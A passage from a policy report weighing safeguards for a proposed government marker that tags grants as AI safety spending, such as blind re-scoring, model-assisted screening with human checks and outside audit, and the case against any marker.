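**Written justification** would take officials about 325 hours if they spent half an hour on each tagged grant. The justification should state the harm, the work that addresses it, the cost of that work and the indicator. For tests of AI systems, it should also give the model version, in line with the reporting standards proposed in *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic claims about AI capabilities. The evidence for this safeguard is indirect. CARE's experts, who had fuller files, rejected far fewer adaptation scores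 than a language model working from short descriptions, so better records should help reviewers confirm correct scores as well as find wrong ones. Applicants could weaken the safeguard by submitting standard text, which they can now produce with a language model in seconds.

In **blind re-scoring**, a second reader scores a sample without seeing the first score. Most aid donors' own reviews are not blind. If two people each re-scored 200 of the 650 tagged grants, they could estimate the share of wrong tags to within about 6 percentage points, and the work would take them 200 hours.

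A random sample is much worse at finding missed grants. The 40 missed grants are among 9,350 untagged ones, so a reader who checked 500 of those would find about two. Re-scoring would also fail if the second readers used the same vague definition, or if the government published the error rate but did not correct the total.

**Language models with human checks** could search and score all 10,000 files at little cost. Silva used a short prompt to screen every paper and a longer one to examine the candidates, which cost about 81 percent less than using the longer prompt on every paper. The second stage dropped 31 percent of the papers that the first had classed as safety.

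A second check matters because it starts from a group with a much higher share of real safety work than the first did. Suppose people read the 650 tagged grants, remove nine in ten of the wrong tags and mistakenly remove one in ten of the correct ones. That would leave 144 correct tags and 49 wrong ones. The share of wrong tags would fall from 75 to about 25 percent, and the total of 193 would be close to the true number, 200.

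Models are accurate enough for this kind of help. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) found about 85 percent agreement between its tool and human coding when extracting information from policy evaluations. But a model's mistakes may all be in the same direction. Silva's first-stage model was told to keep papers when in doubt, and a person who reviewed 30 of its disagreements with a second model sided with it in only 12. In the other 18, it had kept papers it should have dropped. The review also left out papers that both models got wrong.

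A model trained on officials' past scores to tag safety spending would probably reproduce their overtagging. *AI for Climate Finance* (2025), which describes a tool for tracking spending on early warning systems, cautions that development banks' records may contain institutional biases and that the tool shouldn't replace human judgement. Applicants could also revise their proposals and test them on a similar model until they got the score they wanted.

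**Outside audit** is the most expensive check per project, because auditors need access to files and time to question the funder, but it has the best record of finding large errors. The European Court of Auditors' estimate of EU climate spending for 2014–2020 was €72 billion lower than the Commission's. But that audit appeared after the budget period ended, and the auditors could only recommend changes. An audit of a safety marker would be more useful after the first year, before a wrong coefficient or definition spreads to several budgets.

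**Having no target in the first years** requires no extra staff, and it would give a government time to measure its error rate before officials had a strong reason to overtag. But it would also remove pressure for real change, which the EU recovery fund's climate target did seem to create. Some incentives to mistag would also remain. India's gender budget has no minimum share, yet its total jumped when the government started to count free food grain. Agencies that expected a later target might score strictly at first to show easy growth afterwards.

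Human checks on every tagged grant seem the most valuable of these safeguards when safety's share is small, because they correct wrong tags directly. Such checks would be hard to afford for all climate aid, but 650 files is manageable.

### The case against any marker

Critics could reasonably object that a safety marker would give a precise figure for something nobody has defined. For Britain's October 2026 package, totals under the draft marker ranged from £120 million to £415 million. Publishing every total with the scores behind it would be more honest than choosing one, but it might not help much because people tend to quote a single number, often the one that suits them.

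An official definition could also settle a dispute that should stay open. Silva argues that the dominant idea of AI safety leaves out harm to Black people. Of the 2,182 safety papers in the study, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the definition of safety used places most work on social bias under ethics. But the study found papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training, both meant to make models safer, can harm speakers of African American English. Under the narrow version of the draft marker, a grant to study this harm would probably score 0 because it would count as work on bias. Reporting the broad version as well would include such grants, but only as part of a much larger total.

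Paperwork is a more practical objection. In the invented portfolio, reading every file would take 25 hours for each real safety grant. The burden falls a lot if a model does the first search and officials write justifications only for positive scores. Limiting the marker to AI programmes also helps, because real safety spending would be a far smaller share of a whole national budget, and so a larger proportion of tags would be wrong.

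A dedicated budget line would avoid most of this work, and it is clearly better than a marker for money that a government intends from the start to spend on safety. But it misses safety work funded elsewhere, as most of NSF's work on trustworthy AI seems to have been.

Even with a dedicated budget line, someone has to decide what belongs in it. The grants listed by UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, include a project on the safety of AI agents that operate computers and another called "Artificial intelligence Enabled Guide for Investment Strategies". The second may well address a risk to the financial system, but its title doesn't show that, so an official would have to read the file, as they would with a marker.

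A government could also combine a dedicated line with an occasional survey of its other grants, like the Federation of American Scientists' sample of 500. At half an hour per grant, reading 500 files would take 250 hours. If ten were safety work, the estimated share would be 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.1 to 3.6 percent. That would show that safety is a small part of the budget, but it could not reliably show whether the share had doubled since the last survey. A marker could detect such a change only if its error rate stayed low and steady, and the government would still have to re-score a sample to establish that.
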